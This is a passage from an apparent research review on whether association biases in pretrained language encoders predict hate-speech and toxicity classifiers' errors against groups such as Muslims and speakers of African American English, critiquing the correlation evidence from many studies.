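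RoBERTa's average results do not show how much its two versions differ, so a developer who tests one version cannot assume that the result holds for the other. The large version convicted 63.3% of speakers of African American English and 44.2% of speakers of standard English, and it also sentenced speakers of African American English to death more often (42.1% to 31.3%). The base version had a smaller gap in convictions (82.1% to 77.7%) and sentenced speakers of African American English to death less often (24.6% to 28.8%).

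RoBERTa also produced these "decisions" without being fine-tuned to judge cases, whereas the bias transfer hypothesis concerns fine-tuned classifiers. Each decision is a comparison of two words in a blank, which is the same kind of measurement as the adjective score. The experiments show that two measures of the pretrained model both disadvantage speakers of African American English, but not how much of this bias would remain after training on labelled examples. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers mistook African American English for hate speech, but they did not test whether the models that associate the dialect with the most negative adjectives make that mistake most often.

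They also did not test whether adjectives predict verdicts, despite the word "predicts" in the preprint's title, but reported the two side by side. The preprint's figures for individual model versions allow a rough check. Across the seven versions with both a stereotype strength and a gap in conviction rates, the correlation is 0.92. But this comes almost entirely from RoBERTa large and GPT3.5, which have the strongest stereotypes and gaps of 19 and 18 points. Among the other five versions, the correlation is only 0.14. For death sentences, the correlation across eleven versions is 0.40, which could easily be due to chance. RoBERTa base has a stronger stereotype than any version of GPT2, yet it is one of the two versions in which the gap in death sentences is clearly reversed.

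### Muslims and violence

The best-known evidence about religion comes from *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), in which GPT-3 completed the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Of those completions, 66 were violent. Adding positive adjectives about Muslims to the prompt reduced the rate to 20%, which was still higher than for other religious groups.

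*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the test on InstructGPT, a later model trained with human feedback. It found few violent completions and only a weak bias against Muslims. When the prompts used common names associated with each religion instead of the word for the group, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. As with dialect, the association was stronger when the group was implied than when it was named.

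*Probing Toxic Content in Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (Ousidhoum et al., 2021) tests encoders by having them fill in masked words. Its templates name a social group, describe an action with its cause or effect, and leave the last word blank. Logistic regression classifiers then detect whether the words a model predicts make the sentence toxic. The method works for English, French and Arabic models and can reveal toxic predictions in harmless contexts. But it measures only overall toxicity, so it does not distinguish an accusation of terrorism from an ordinary insult.

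Older, static embeddings show a consistent negative association with Muslims. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2019) examined seven sets of pretrained embeddings, projecting 3,623 words from a sentiment lexicon onto an axis in each that ran from words about Christians to words about Muslims. Negative words showed a mild to moderate tendency to fall toward the Muslim end, and 16 other lexicons gave the same result. On another axis, from religious to non-religious people, the result depended on the choice of sentiment words: the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from WEAT suggested a bias against religious faith, while most of the larger lexicons suggested a mild bias against the lack of faith.

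Contextual models give less consistent results. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) learned a direction for pleasantness from 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. They then wrote 4,096 phrases that end in "person" and describe the person by twelve attributes, including age, race, religion and sexual orientation. The position of "person" along the direction measures how strongly the model associates the person described with pleasantness. The effect sizes below compare phrases that differ in one attribute, and a positive number means that the first group is more strongly associated with pleasantness.

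| Comparison | RoBERTa | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian / Muslim | −0.63 | 0.27 | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| Heterosexual / homosexual | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Cisgender / transgender | 1.22 | 1.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| White / black | 0.14 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.31 | −0.08 |

In all five models, "heterosexual" and "cisgender" had more pleasant associations than their counterparts, though the size of the difference varied widely. On religion, the associations in ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) favoured Christians, and those in RoBERTa favoured Muslims. RoBERTa's result is less reliable, because word positions along its pleasantness direction correlated with human ratings at only 0.48, compared with 0.73 for ALBERT and 0.81 for GPT-Neo.

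The form of the sentence also affected the result. GPT-Neo slightly favoured Muslims in the table, but when Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues tried shorter phrases with five attributes in every possible order, 65% of the most pleasant tenth contained "Christian" and 35% "Muslim". Whether a developer finds a bias against Muslims could therefore depend on the encoder and the template. The team did not test whether any of these scores predict a classifier's errors.

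### Crime words in training data

One explanation for such associations is that they come from the text used for training. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined this for a collection of some 400 million images and captions from the web, which developers use to train models that link images with text. An object detector found the people in the images, and two further classifiers labelled their apparent gender and their race or ethnicity. The team then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and computed, for each group,

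change = (share of the group in images with crime words) / (share of the group in all images) − 1.

People who looked Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often in images with crime words as in all images (+206%). Men (+57%) and Black (+51%), Southeast Asian (+20%), Latino (+19%) and South Asian (+13%) people also appeared more often in images with crime words, while White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often.

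Sentiment followed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 40% of those for people who looked Middle Eastern were negative, the highest share of any racial or ethnic group. The negative share was 33% for men and 21% for women.

The labels record appearance rather than religion, so they are only indirect evidence about Muslims. They are also uncertain, since Cohen's kappa for race, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.64 between the classifier and human annotators and 0.65 between two humans. A caption also describes the whole image, so a crime word may refer to someone other than the labelled person.

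Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether these statistics predict what a model learns, but they obtained clear results only for gender. They compared the share of women in images whose captions contain a word such as "sailor" with how strongly CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, links that word to images of women. Their formula for CLIP closely resembles WEAT's. Across more than two thousand words for social roles, the two measures had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test images. For race, too few words occurred with non-white people to support a conclusion. The association between Middle Eastern people and crime is therefore well documented in the captions but not in the models trained on them. Even the gender result links training data only to upstream bias, not upstream bias to a classifier's errors.

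### Emotions in an encoder's training text and its classifier

In *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2023) traced associations between social groups and four emotions (anger, fear, joy and sadness) from pretraining text to the predictions of a fine-tuned classifier. Using 735 emotion words, they counted how often each emotion occurred in the same sentence as terms for a social group. The table gives fear's share of the total for each religion, in two texts used to pretrain BERT and in the 10,030 labelled examples they used for fine-tuning and validation.

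| Text | Christian | Muslim | Jewish |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 9.8% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| BookCorpus | 14.7% | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| Labelled examples | 36.8% | 62.2% | 75.0% |

Kadan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to choose among four emotions, including joy, anger and fear, and tested it on sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. For example, BERT assigned joy to "Tasha fell in love with the Christian man's looks", while one of the team's classifiers assigned fear to a similar sentence about a Muslim man. On 104 sentences for each religion, BERT predicted joy less than half as often for one group as for the other. Its joy scores were higher on average for Christians, and its anger and fear scores were slightly higher for Muslims.

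The labelled examples contain the same association as the pretraining text, in a stronger form, so this apparent transfer may come from fine-tuning instead. Kadan and colleagues did not measure the association inside BERT before fine-tuning, so their results cannot separate the two sources. The difference between models also makes the source harder to identify. GPT-2's fear scores were clearly higher for Muslims, while XLNet's showed no significant difference, although XLNet's pretraining text includes both Wikipedia and BookCorpus and the fine-tuning examples were the same.

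The team's figures for race give a better hint about the source. In Wikipedia, the emotions were distributed almost identically for African Americans and European Americans, with differences of less than a third of a percentage point. In BookCorpus they were within three points. The labelled examples were much less balanced:

| Emotion | African American share | European American share | Group with higher BERT scores |
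|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 52% | 23% | no clear difference |
| Fear | 11% | 31% | European American |
| Joy | 13% | 34% | European American |
| Sadness | 24% | 12% | African American |

The classifier's scores followed the labelled examples for three of the four emotions. This suggests that fine-tuning was an important source of the bias, although word counts are a crude summary of what a model learns from a text. The shares for African Americans appear to be based on only about 46 co-occurrences.

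An emotion classifier predicting fear is also different from a toxicity classifier wrongly flagging text as harmful. There is even less evidence on extremism and discrimination, because none of the studies in this section measures either as a separate concept in an encoder and then tests whether it is related to a text classifier's errors.

### Accused or victim

A group may be associated with violence because text often describes its members as accused of violence, or because text often describes them as victims of it. Rozado raised this ambiguity as a problem for sentiment lexicons, which label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative. The two words contribute equally to a negative score, even though "sufferer" invites sympathy and "uncompassionate" suggests a fault of character.

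The same ambiguity affects most of the measurements above. The unpleasant words that Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used include "murder", "jail" and "prison" along with "grief", "sickness" and "poverty". In the counts by Kadan and colleagues, "fear" next to "Muslim" could mean other people's fear of Muslims or the fear that Muslims feel after an attack. A caption about the funeral of a murdered shopkeeper would count as crime-related in the LAION audit. The verdict prompts of Hofmann and colleagues avoid the problem because the speaker is explicitly the accused.

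When a model associates a group with discrimination, the more natural interpretation is often that the group is the victim. People who write about racism, homophobia or Islamophobia name the groups that face it, so an encoder could place "gay" close to "discrimination" even if it were trained only on sympathetic articles. An association with extremism more often reflects an accusation against the group, but reports of far-right attacks on mosques also put "Muslim" near words for extremism.

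The two readings can lead to different errors in a toxicity classifier. Consider two comments:

- "My Muslim neighbour bought a van" is harmless.
- "The Muslims on our street had it coming", written after an attack, is toxic because it excuses violence.

Suppose a classifier flags every comment that scores at least 0.5, and has learned that accusations against a group are usually toxic while reports of a group's suffering are usually harmless. Suppose also that a link between "Muslim" and the accused adds 0.3 to the score, while a link to victims subtracts 0.3.

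| Comment | No association | Linked to the accused | Linked to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My Muslim neighbour bought a van" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| "The Muslims on our street had it coming" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

An encoder that associates Muslims with "violence" may link them to either the accused or the victims. A classifier built on it would wrongly flag harmless comments about Muslims in the first case and miss toxic ones in the second. A study that measured only false positives would detect a problem only in the first case, even though the association with "violence" is the same in both.

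The distinction matters less if the classifier treats any closeness to violence as a sign of toxicity. Both kinds of association then raise the score, so the comment about the van could be wrongly flagged either way, as could a comment in which a Muslim describes being attacked. To predict errors from an association with violence, a researcher would therefore need to know which role the encoder associates with the group and whether the classifier distinguishes between the roles.

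Rozado tried to answer the first question for static embeddings by comparing the axis for each group with 3,872 axes between opposites, such as "unintelligent" and "intelligent". Political conservatives also scored negatively, and the words closest to them included "intolerant", "narrowminded" and "uncooperative". These are faults of character, so the negative score did not mainly reflect suffering. A researcher could run a similar test on an encoder by checking which side of an axis from "victim" to "perpetrator" an identity term falls on.

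## Do association scores correlate with classifier bias?

Researchers can check whether association scores predict a classifier's errors by measuring both in many models and seeing whether they rise together. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this for WEAT and static embeddings and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. Later studies have reported correlations from −0.58 to 0.91. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

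### Word embeddings with more and less bias

The comparison needs embeddings with different amounts of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues produced them by using two debiasing methods both to reduce bias and to increase it. The first method removes sentences from the training text. Removing some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", reduces the bias, and removing sentences such as "He was a talented housekeeper" increases it. The second method, Attract-Repel, adjusts trained embeddings by moving chosen pairs of words closer together and others further apart. It can move "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse.

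The team measured each set of embeddings with WEAT and then trained a system on it, keeping the embeddings fixed. One task was coreference resolution, working out which words in a text refer to the same person. The test set, WinoBias, has sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and a biased system makes more mistakes when the pronoun is "she". The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The team labelled ten thousand English test tweets by hand as targeting men, women or neither. The Spanish data had labels for tweets aimed at women and at migrants.

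For each system that detects hateful tweets, the researchers measured the gap between groups in recall (the share of hateful tweets caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). They used equivalent measures for coreference systems.

| Task and bias | Correlation with WEAT, word2vec | Correlation with WEAT, fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | moderate positive, recall and precision | none |
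| English hate speech, gender | none overall | none overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | none | moderate negative, precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | negative, precision, in some conditions | positive, recall, only after changes to the training text |

The lack of an overall correlation in English hate speech masks two opposite trends in recall. The recall gap rose with WEAT when the team changed the bias with Attract-Repel, but fell as WEAT rose when they changed the training text. If WEAT captured the property that causes the gap, the method used to change the score should not matter. The precision gap also depended on the embedding algorithm. With fastText, precision before any changes was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

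However, these experiments were a weak test for hate speech. The English WEAT lists compare men and women on career versus family, mathematics versus art, and science versus art. Moving "she" closer to "algebra" has no obvious reason to help a system detect abuse of women. The Spanish test for migrants used pleasant and unpleasant words, but it represented the groups by first names, which are rare in tweets because people use account names.

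Precision is also a poor substitute for the false positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whether they concern men or women. Of 1,000 tweets about men, 100 are hateful, so the detector flags 80 hateful and 45 harmless tweets, and its precision is 64%. Of 1,000 tweets about women, 300 are hateful, so it flags 240 hateful and 35 harmless tweets, and its precision is 87%. The precision gap is 23 points although the false positive rates are equal. (The appendix by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues prints the condition for equal false positive rates as the definition of equal precision, but their experiments used precision.)

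### Matching the words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists drawn from the test data. For WinoBias they used its stereotypically male and female occupations with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech they scored each word w by its pointwise mutual information with the label,

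log₂ [P(w | hateful tweets) / P(w)].

A word that makes up 0.4% of the words in hateful tweets and 0.1% of all words scores log₂ 4 = 2. The researchers chose the hateful list by hand from the 40 highest-scoring words, and found words typical of each group in a similar way. They also added a comparison between tweets that a dialect model classified as white-sounding and tweets it classified as African American-sounding.

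They produced 45 sets of embeddings by varying the strength of the two debiasing methods, and measured each set with WEAT and Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB). RNSB trains a logistic regression classifier to separate two sets of words (positive and negative words in the original version), then compares the classifier's scores for words about each group. The table gives the range of rank correlations across both embedding algorithms and all performance gaps.

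| Downstream gap | WEAT, original lists | WEAT, matched lists | RNSB, matched lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.29 |

The WinoBias result shows that the wrong word lists can hide a strong relation. But Katô and Miyao changed both the lists used to measure bias and the words they moved to alter the embeddings. They moved words about careers, science and art with the original lists, and the occupations and pronouns that WinoBias tests with the matched lists. Part of the rise in correlation from about 0 to 0.9 may therefore come from greater variation in the embeddings' occupational bias rather than from better measurement. Even with the strong correlation, WEAT was not a safe substitute for testing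 the system, because embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of around 0.1 in F1 on WinoBias.

Association scores may be very weakly related to classifier bias in hate speech detection. If embeddings link one group more closely to hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets about that group, which raises recall and lowers precision. All eight WEAT correlations with the recall and precision gaps (for gender and race, with each embedding algorithm) have the predicted sign, but they come from overlapping data, so they are not independent evidence. Of the 24 hate speech correlations with matched lists, only one (0.33) is significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce.

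Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in how closely they resemble the association test, though they could not confirm this explanation. WinoBias in effect tests whether "physician" goes with "he" or "she", and WEAT tests the same thing in the embeddings. Hate speech detection also depends on the rest of the tweet, because a hateful word alone does not make a tweet hate speech.

The labelled examples may also matter. A coreference system has to rely on its embeddings when a sentence leaves the pronoun ambiguous, whereas a hate speech detector learns from thousands of labels which words indicate hate speech. A third possibility is that the gaps varied too little for a correlation to show. In the original study, the recall gap for English hate speech stayed within a narrow range however much WEAT changed. Toxicity classification is much more like hate speech detection than coreference,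 so the low correlations are the better guide to what to expect from toxicity classifiers.

### Contextual encoders

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the relation to be harder to find in larger models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their study is especially relevant because its downstream measure was the false positive rate on the Jigsaw comments and HateXplain, a hate speech dataset.

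One upstream measure, CEAT, adapts WEAT to contextual embeddings. The other, ILPS, measures how much mentioning a group raises the probability that the model fills a blank with a word such as "happy". The team first used pleasant and unpleasant words, then repeated CEAT with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words chosen from the Jigsaw comments.

| Downstream data | Upstream measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
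|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | CEAT, pleasantness | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| Jigsaw | CEAT, toxicity | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Jigsaw | ILPS, pleasantness | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| HateXplain | CEAT, pleasantness | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| HateXplain | CEAT, toxicity | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| HateXplain | ILPS, pleasantness | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.38 |

With 19 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. None of the Jigsaw correlations is significant, and only two of the HateXplain correlations are, both for race. Replacing pleasantness with toxicity raised all six CEAT correlations, which supports the view that mismatched concepts hide part of the relation. It also suggests that association with toxic words predicts false toxicity flags better than general association with unpleasantness does.

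Cao and colleagues correlated the variance of the scores across groups, so their results do not show whether the same groups are at risk upstream and downstream. If an encoder linked Muslims to unpleasant words and its classifier wrongly flagged comments about Christians, both variances would be high and the model would count as evidence that the two measures agree. A developer who used the encoder's scores to predict whose comments the classifier would wrongly flag would pick the wrong group.

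Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, widened the range of bias by testing seven encoders in their original form and after each of three debiasing methods, 28 models in all. Their upstream scores measured how often a model rates a stereotypical sentence as more likely than its counterpart. Downstream, they measured gender bias in predicting professions from biographies, rating how similar two sentences are, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

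They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. When they measured the encoders before fine-tuning, the nine values ranged from −0.20 to 0.53, and two were significant. After fine-tuning, the values ranged from −0.17 to 0.38, and one was significant. Even τ = 0.53 means the two measures disagree on the order of roughly a quarter of all pairs. The tests also make significance too easy to reach, because they treat four versions of one encoder as independent models.

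Debiasing lowered the upstream scores, but bias tended to increase in the profession and inference tasks. Kaneko and colleagues followed two of the encoders through 5,500 steps of fine-tuning and found that downstream bias grew in both the original and debiased versions. They attribute this to the task's texts, which mention men more often than women, and to its labels. For example, an annotator who marks "A woman is walking" as following from "A nurse is walking" adds a stereotype that neither sentence contains.

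Debiasing reduced bias only in the similarity task, which also had the τ of 0.53. That task has only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for professions and 393,000 for inference. The pretrained model's associations may therefore matter most when a developer has few labelled examples. However, the similarity data were also the least imbalanced between men and women, and three tasks are too few to separate the two explanations.

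Delobelle and colleagues found that upstream measures do not agree with each other. They scored 20 random sets of professions for gender bias with a sentence version of WEAT, using several supposedly neutral templates. The scores from "There is the _" and "The _ is there" had a slightly negative correlation, although the templates contain the same words. Using the embedding of the target word instead of BERT's [CLS] token made the results more consistent across templates. They also fine-tuned five models to predict professions. A measure based on the target word's embedding correlated strongly with the downstream gap, and the CrowS-Pairs score correlated less strongly. With only five models, though, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant, so this is weak evidence about which measure to prefer.

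### The same score on different texts

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, showed how much a result can depend on the texts used for the upstream score. Their upstream score was compression, which measures how much a model's embeddings shorten the description of the gender labels. Compression is higher when a probe can extract gender more easily. They tested RoBERTa profession classifiers like those of Orgad and colleagues, including some fine-tuned on biographies without words such as "he" and "she".

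When the team computed compression on the biographies, it explained 56.7% of the variation in a measure of downstream bias (r² = 0.567, a correlation of about 0.75). When they computed it for the same models on WinoBias sentences, it explained only 2.5% (r² = 0.025), even though both datasets concern gender and occupations.

The strong correlation is between two properties of classifiers that had already been fine-tuned. The models all started from RoBERTa and differed in their fine-tuning data, and the compression scores were measured after fine-tuning. The correlation is therefore not evidence that a classifier's bias can be predicted from its pretrained model, either. A developer choosing between encoders needs a score from before fine-tuning.

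Downstream measures can be just as unstable. Orgad and Belinkov tested one classifier on the original biographies and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. They correlated the gap between women and men in each profession with the share of women in that profession's training examples:

| Gap between women and men | Original test set | Balanced by repeating examples | Balanced by removing examples |
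|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Precision | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |

The correlation for precision changed sign because precision depends on how many examples of each profession come from women and men, just as it depended on the share of hateful tweets in the example above. This is another reason to put little weight on the precision results for hate speech. The false positive rate is much steadier.

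### Links to a group and errors for its members

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that there is no reason to expect a correlation. They define fairness as a system working equally well for different groups of users. This differs from making equally few errors on texts about different groups, because people often write about groups they do not belong to.

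Their thought experiment has four groups, from the north, east, west and south, and a sentiment classifier that classifies one word at a time. Each group uses four words equally often: one positive word, one neutral word, one negative word, and the name of one other group as an insult. Southerners, for example, use "northern" as an insult, and northerners use "eastern". The classifier learns a biased association between all four group names and negative sentiment, yet it classifies every group's words correctly. If a developer removes the link between "northern" and negative sentiment, the classifier no longer classifies the southerners' insult correctly, and northerners don't benefit because they never use the word.

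The argument is valid, but it excludes the error that matters in toxicity detection, which is flagging harmless remarks. Nobody in the example uses "northern" harmlessly, so the word's false positive rate is undefined. Suppose instead that southerners use "northern" as an insult 250 times and northerners use it 100 times in harmless remarks about themselves. The word is negative in 250 of 350 cases, so a classifier that sees only the word is most accurate if it always calls it negative. The association then directly causes errors against the group it describes, because the classifier wrongly flags all 100 of the northerners' remarks.

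Cabello and colleagues acknowledge that association scores and classifier bias can be linked if members of a group use its name more often than others do, or in different ways. They think this is mostly not the case, citing research on how people write about others. Democrats on Twitter, for instance, mention Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans do. But gay people can suffer from false flags without using the word "gay" more than anyone else, if they write sentences like "I am a gay man" while other people use the word as an insult. Dixon and colleagues found this pattern in Wikipedia comments.

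The team also compared 13 encoders on three measures of gender association and two measures of whether a model's guesses for a missing word match men's answers better than women's. They printed only the signs of the six correlations and concluded that bias and fairness are unrelated. Calculated from the scores in their tables, five of the correlations are between −0.15 and 0.19, and the sixth is 0.61, which would mean that more biased models have a larger gap between men and women. These calculations ignore the sign of the one association measure that can be strongly negative. With 13 models, any correlation above 0.55 is significant at the 5% level, but one such result in six could easily be chance. The data therefore neither establish a relation nor rule out a moderate one.

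Large generative models can also show a strong association that barely affects their decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models on Chilean surnames. When asked to divide 100 points among levels of social status based only on a surname, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the top level 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. But when the models scored applicants with identical qualifications, surnames made almost no difference. In five models, including Gemini, the effect was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

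Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Decisions hardly differed between surnames in any model, so the association scores had little to predict. The applications also contained clear evidence of merit, so the models may have relied less on names than they would with a short, ambiguous comment.

### Poor measures and a fair test

A low correlation between association scores and classifier bias could mean that the bias transfer hypothesis is false or that the measures are flawed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) makes this point about studies that use different metrics upstream and downstream. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) borrows two requirements from psychological testing that help to separate these explanations. A measure should be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree, and it should have construct validity, meaning that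 it measures what the researcher intends.

The effect of low reliability follows from a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(upstream reliability × downstream reliability).

If the true correlation is 0.8 and both measures have a reliability of 0.4, the expected observed correlation is only 0.32. Delobelle and colleagues found disagreement between templates, which suggests that some association scores have low reliability.

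If this reply is right, the hypothesis could still be true, but the scores are still of little use to a developer who wants a warning about false flags. The developer has only the observed score, and a noisy score predicts poorly even if the property behind it has a strong effect. Better measures might help. Orgad and colleagues found compression much more reliable than CEAT, and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024), in *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, concluded that probing of this kind predicts downstream bias.

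Matching the upstream score to the task by using the task's own words and texts, as in the strongest results for WinoBias and the biographies, comes close to testing the task itself. The score also loses its main practical advantage, which is that a developer can compute it before collecting the task's data. A useful score has to concern the same groups and the same kind of harm as the classifier's errors, but still work on texts from outside the task.

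To test an association score, researchers should vary the bias of the pretrained model and keep the labelled examples and test set fixed. Otherwise, differences in architecture or fine-tuning data could create a correlation or hide one. *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) compared upstream measures by simulating pretraining with different biases. Steed and colleagues changed RoBERTa and measured false toxicity flags after fine-tuning.

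The downstream measure should be the false positive rate for each group, averaged over several fine-tuning runs to reduce random variation. A study also needs about 29 independent models to detect a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability, and about 85 to detect one of 0.3. Cao and colleagues used 19 models, Cabello and colleagues 13, and Delobelle and colleagues 5, so all three studies could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

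## Profanity associations and hate speech detection

A toxicity classifier is meant to detect abuse, so an encoder's associations between identity terms and swear words may predict the classifier's errors better than associations with general unpleasantness. Cao and colleagues had found some support for this when they replaced unpleasant words with toxic ones. In *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, Elsafoury (2023) uses "systematic offensive stereotyping" to mean an association between profanity and marginalised groups. Elsafoury built a profanity test for the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and compared the results with the accuracy and fairness of hate speech detectors built on the same encoders.

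### Profane and pleasant versions of a sentence

The test combines 21 pairs of templates with 78 identity terms, which gives 1,638 sentence pairs. Sixteen of the template pairs have the form "You are a vile …" and "You are a wonderful …", and the other five differ in the verb, as in "hate …" and "love …". Elsafoury got the words by asking GPT-3 for lists of offensive and nice words. The identity terms cover gender, race, sexual orientation, religion, disability and social class.

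The score for each sentence is a pseudo-log-likelihood, a method that Elsafoury took from CrowS-Pairs. The program masks the words that both versions share, one at a time, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the encoder gives them:

score(S) = sum over shared words u of log P(u | the rest of S).

The final figure for a group is

(pairs in which the profane version scores higher) / (all pairs for that group).

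Elsafoury treats 0.5 as neutral and counts an encoder as biased only if the figure is higher.

The sum includes "You", "are" and "a" as well as the identity term, and this can distort the result. One pair of templates is "You are a moronic …" and "You are a incredible …". The second is ungrammatical, so an encoder should give "a" a low probability there. With invented probabilities, the calculation for "Arab" might look like this:

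| Masked word | Probability with "moronic" | Probability with "incredible" |
|---|---|---|
| You | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| are | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Arab | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Sum of logarithms | −7.93 | −9.03 |

The profane version scores higher, although the encoder assigns "Arab" three times the probability after "incredible". Four of the 21 pairs have such an error in only one version, two on the profane side and two on the pleasant side. Grammar may also affect comparisons between attributes, because "You are a vile woman" is a normal sentence and "You are a vile deaf" is not. A figure of 0.5 therefore does not reliably indicate neutrality. The figure also ignores how far apart the two scores are, as Elsafoury (2023) acknowledges in *Darkness Cannot Drive Out Darkness*, the thesis that includes this study.

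### Higher scores for Christians and heterosexuals

In each cell below, the first number is for marginalised groups and the second for non-marginalised groups. The test had no terms for people without disabilities.

| Attribute | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.476 / 0.510 | 0.517 / 0.421 | 0.448 / 0.435 |
| Race | 0.580 / 0.501 | 0.519 / 0.472 | 0.542 / 0.589 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.576 / 0.714 | 0.666 / 0.761 | 0.671 / 0.642 |
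| Religion | 0.523 / 0.555 | 0.561 / 0.603 | 0.495 / 0.555 |
| Social class | 0.560 / 0.480 | 0.391 / 0.338 | 0.492 / 0.457 |
| Disability | 0.682 / – | 0.539 / – | 0.666 / – |

The marginalised groups scored higher in 8 of the 15 comparisons, about what chance would give, and Elsafoury found no statistically significant difference. All three encoders associated profanity more with "catholic", "christian" and "protestant" than with the terms for other religions. Elsafoury suggests that the encoders treat any mention of religion or sexual orientation as taboo. Small samples may also explain the lack of a significant difference. The non-marginalised side of sexual orientation has only two terms, "heterosexual" and "cisgender", so BERT's 0.714 represents 30 of 42 pairs. The figure for marginalised religions is an average across Muslims, Jews, Buddhists, Sikhs and Taoists, so it could hide a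 strong association with any one of them.

To check the scores, Elsafoury compared them with a survey of people aged 15 to 30 in four countries about their experience of online hate and extremism. In the United States, 60% of ethnic minority respondents, 61% of LGBTQ respondents and 44% of women had experienced it. BERT's scores for the same groups are 0.580, 0.576 and 0.476, and they correlate above 0.99 with the figures from each of the four countries. But there are only three groups, and women have both the lowest figure in every country and the lowest BERT score, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The survey also measures what people experience, so the comparison does not show that BERT associates any group with extremism.

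### What three points can show

Elsafoury fine-tuned the encoders on six datasets of insults, racism, sexism, aggression and toxicity, and correlated the resulting F1 scores with the profanity scores for marginalised groups. The six datasets and six attributes give 36 correlations, which range from −0.999 to 0.966, and 15 are positive. Each correlation is calculated from only three points, one per encoder.

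The significance of such a correlation has a simple geometric form. Subtracting the mean from three numbers leaves three numbers that add up to zero, so they form a vector in a plane. The correlation between two sets of three numbers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the sets are unrelated and normally distributed, every angle from 0° to 180° is equally likely. The chance of a correlation at least as strong as r, in either direction, is therefore

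p = arccos(|r|) / 90°.

For p to be below 0.05, the angle must be within 4.5° of 0° or 180°, so the correlation must exceed 0.9969 (the cosine of 4.5°) in absolute value. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8°, which gives a p of 0.29.

Only two of the 36 published correlations exceed 0.997 in absolute value, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce 1.8 (36 × 0.05). A third, printed as −0.996, is borderline, since recalculating it from the rounded F1 scores gives −0.99697 and the exact threshold is 0.99692. Ten of the 36 are stronger than 0.9, which is also consistent with chance, since unrelated numbers would produce 10.3 on average.

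The two correlations that pass are both −0.999, for gender and religion on a dataset of aggressive Wikipedia comments. They are practically the same result, because the encoders' scores for women and for marginalised religions are almost perfectly correlated. The encoders' F1 scores on this dataset are 0.937, 0.939 and 0.934, so close that another round of fine-tuning might change their ranking.

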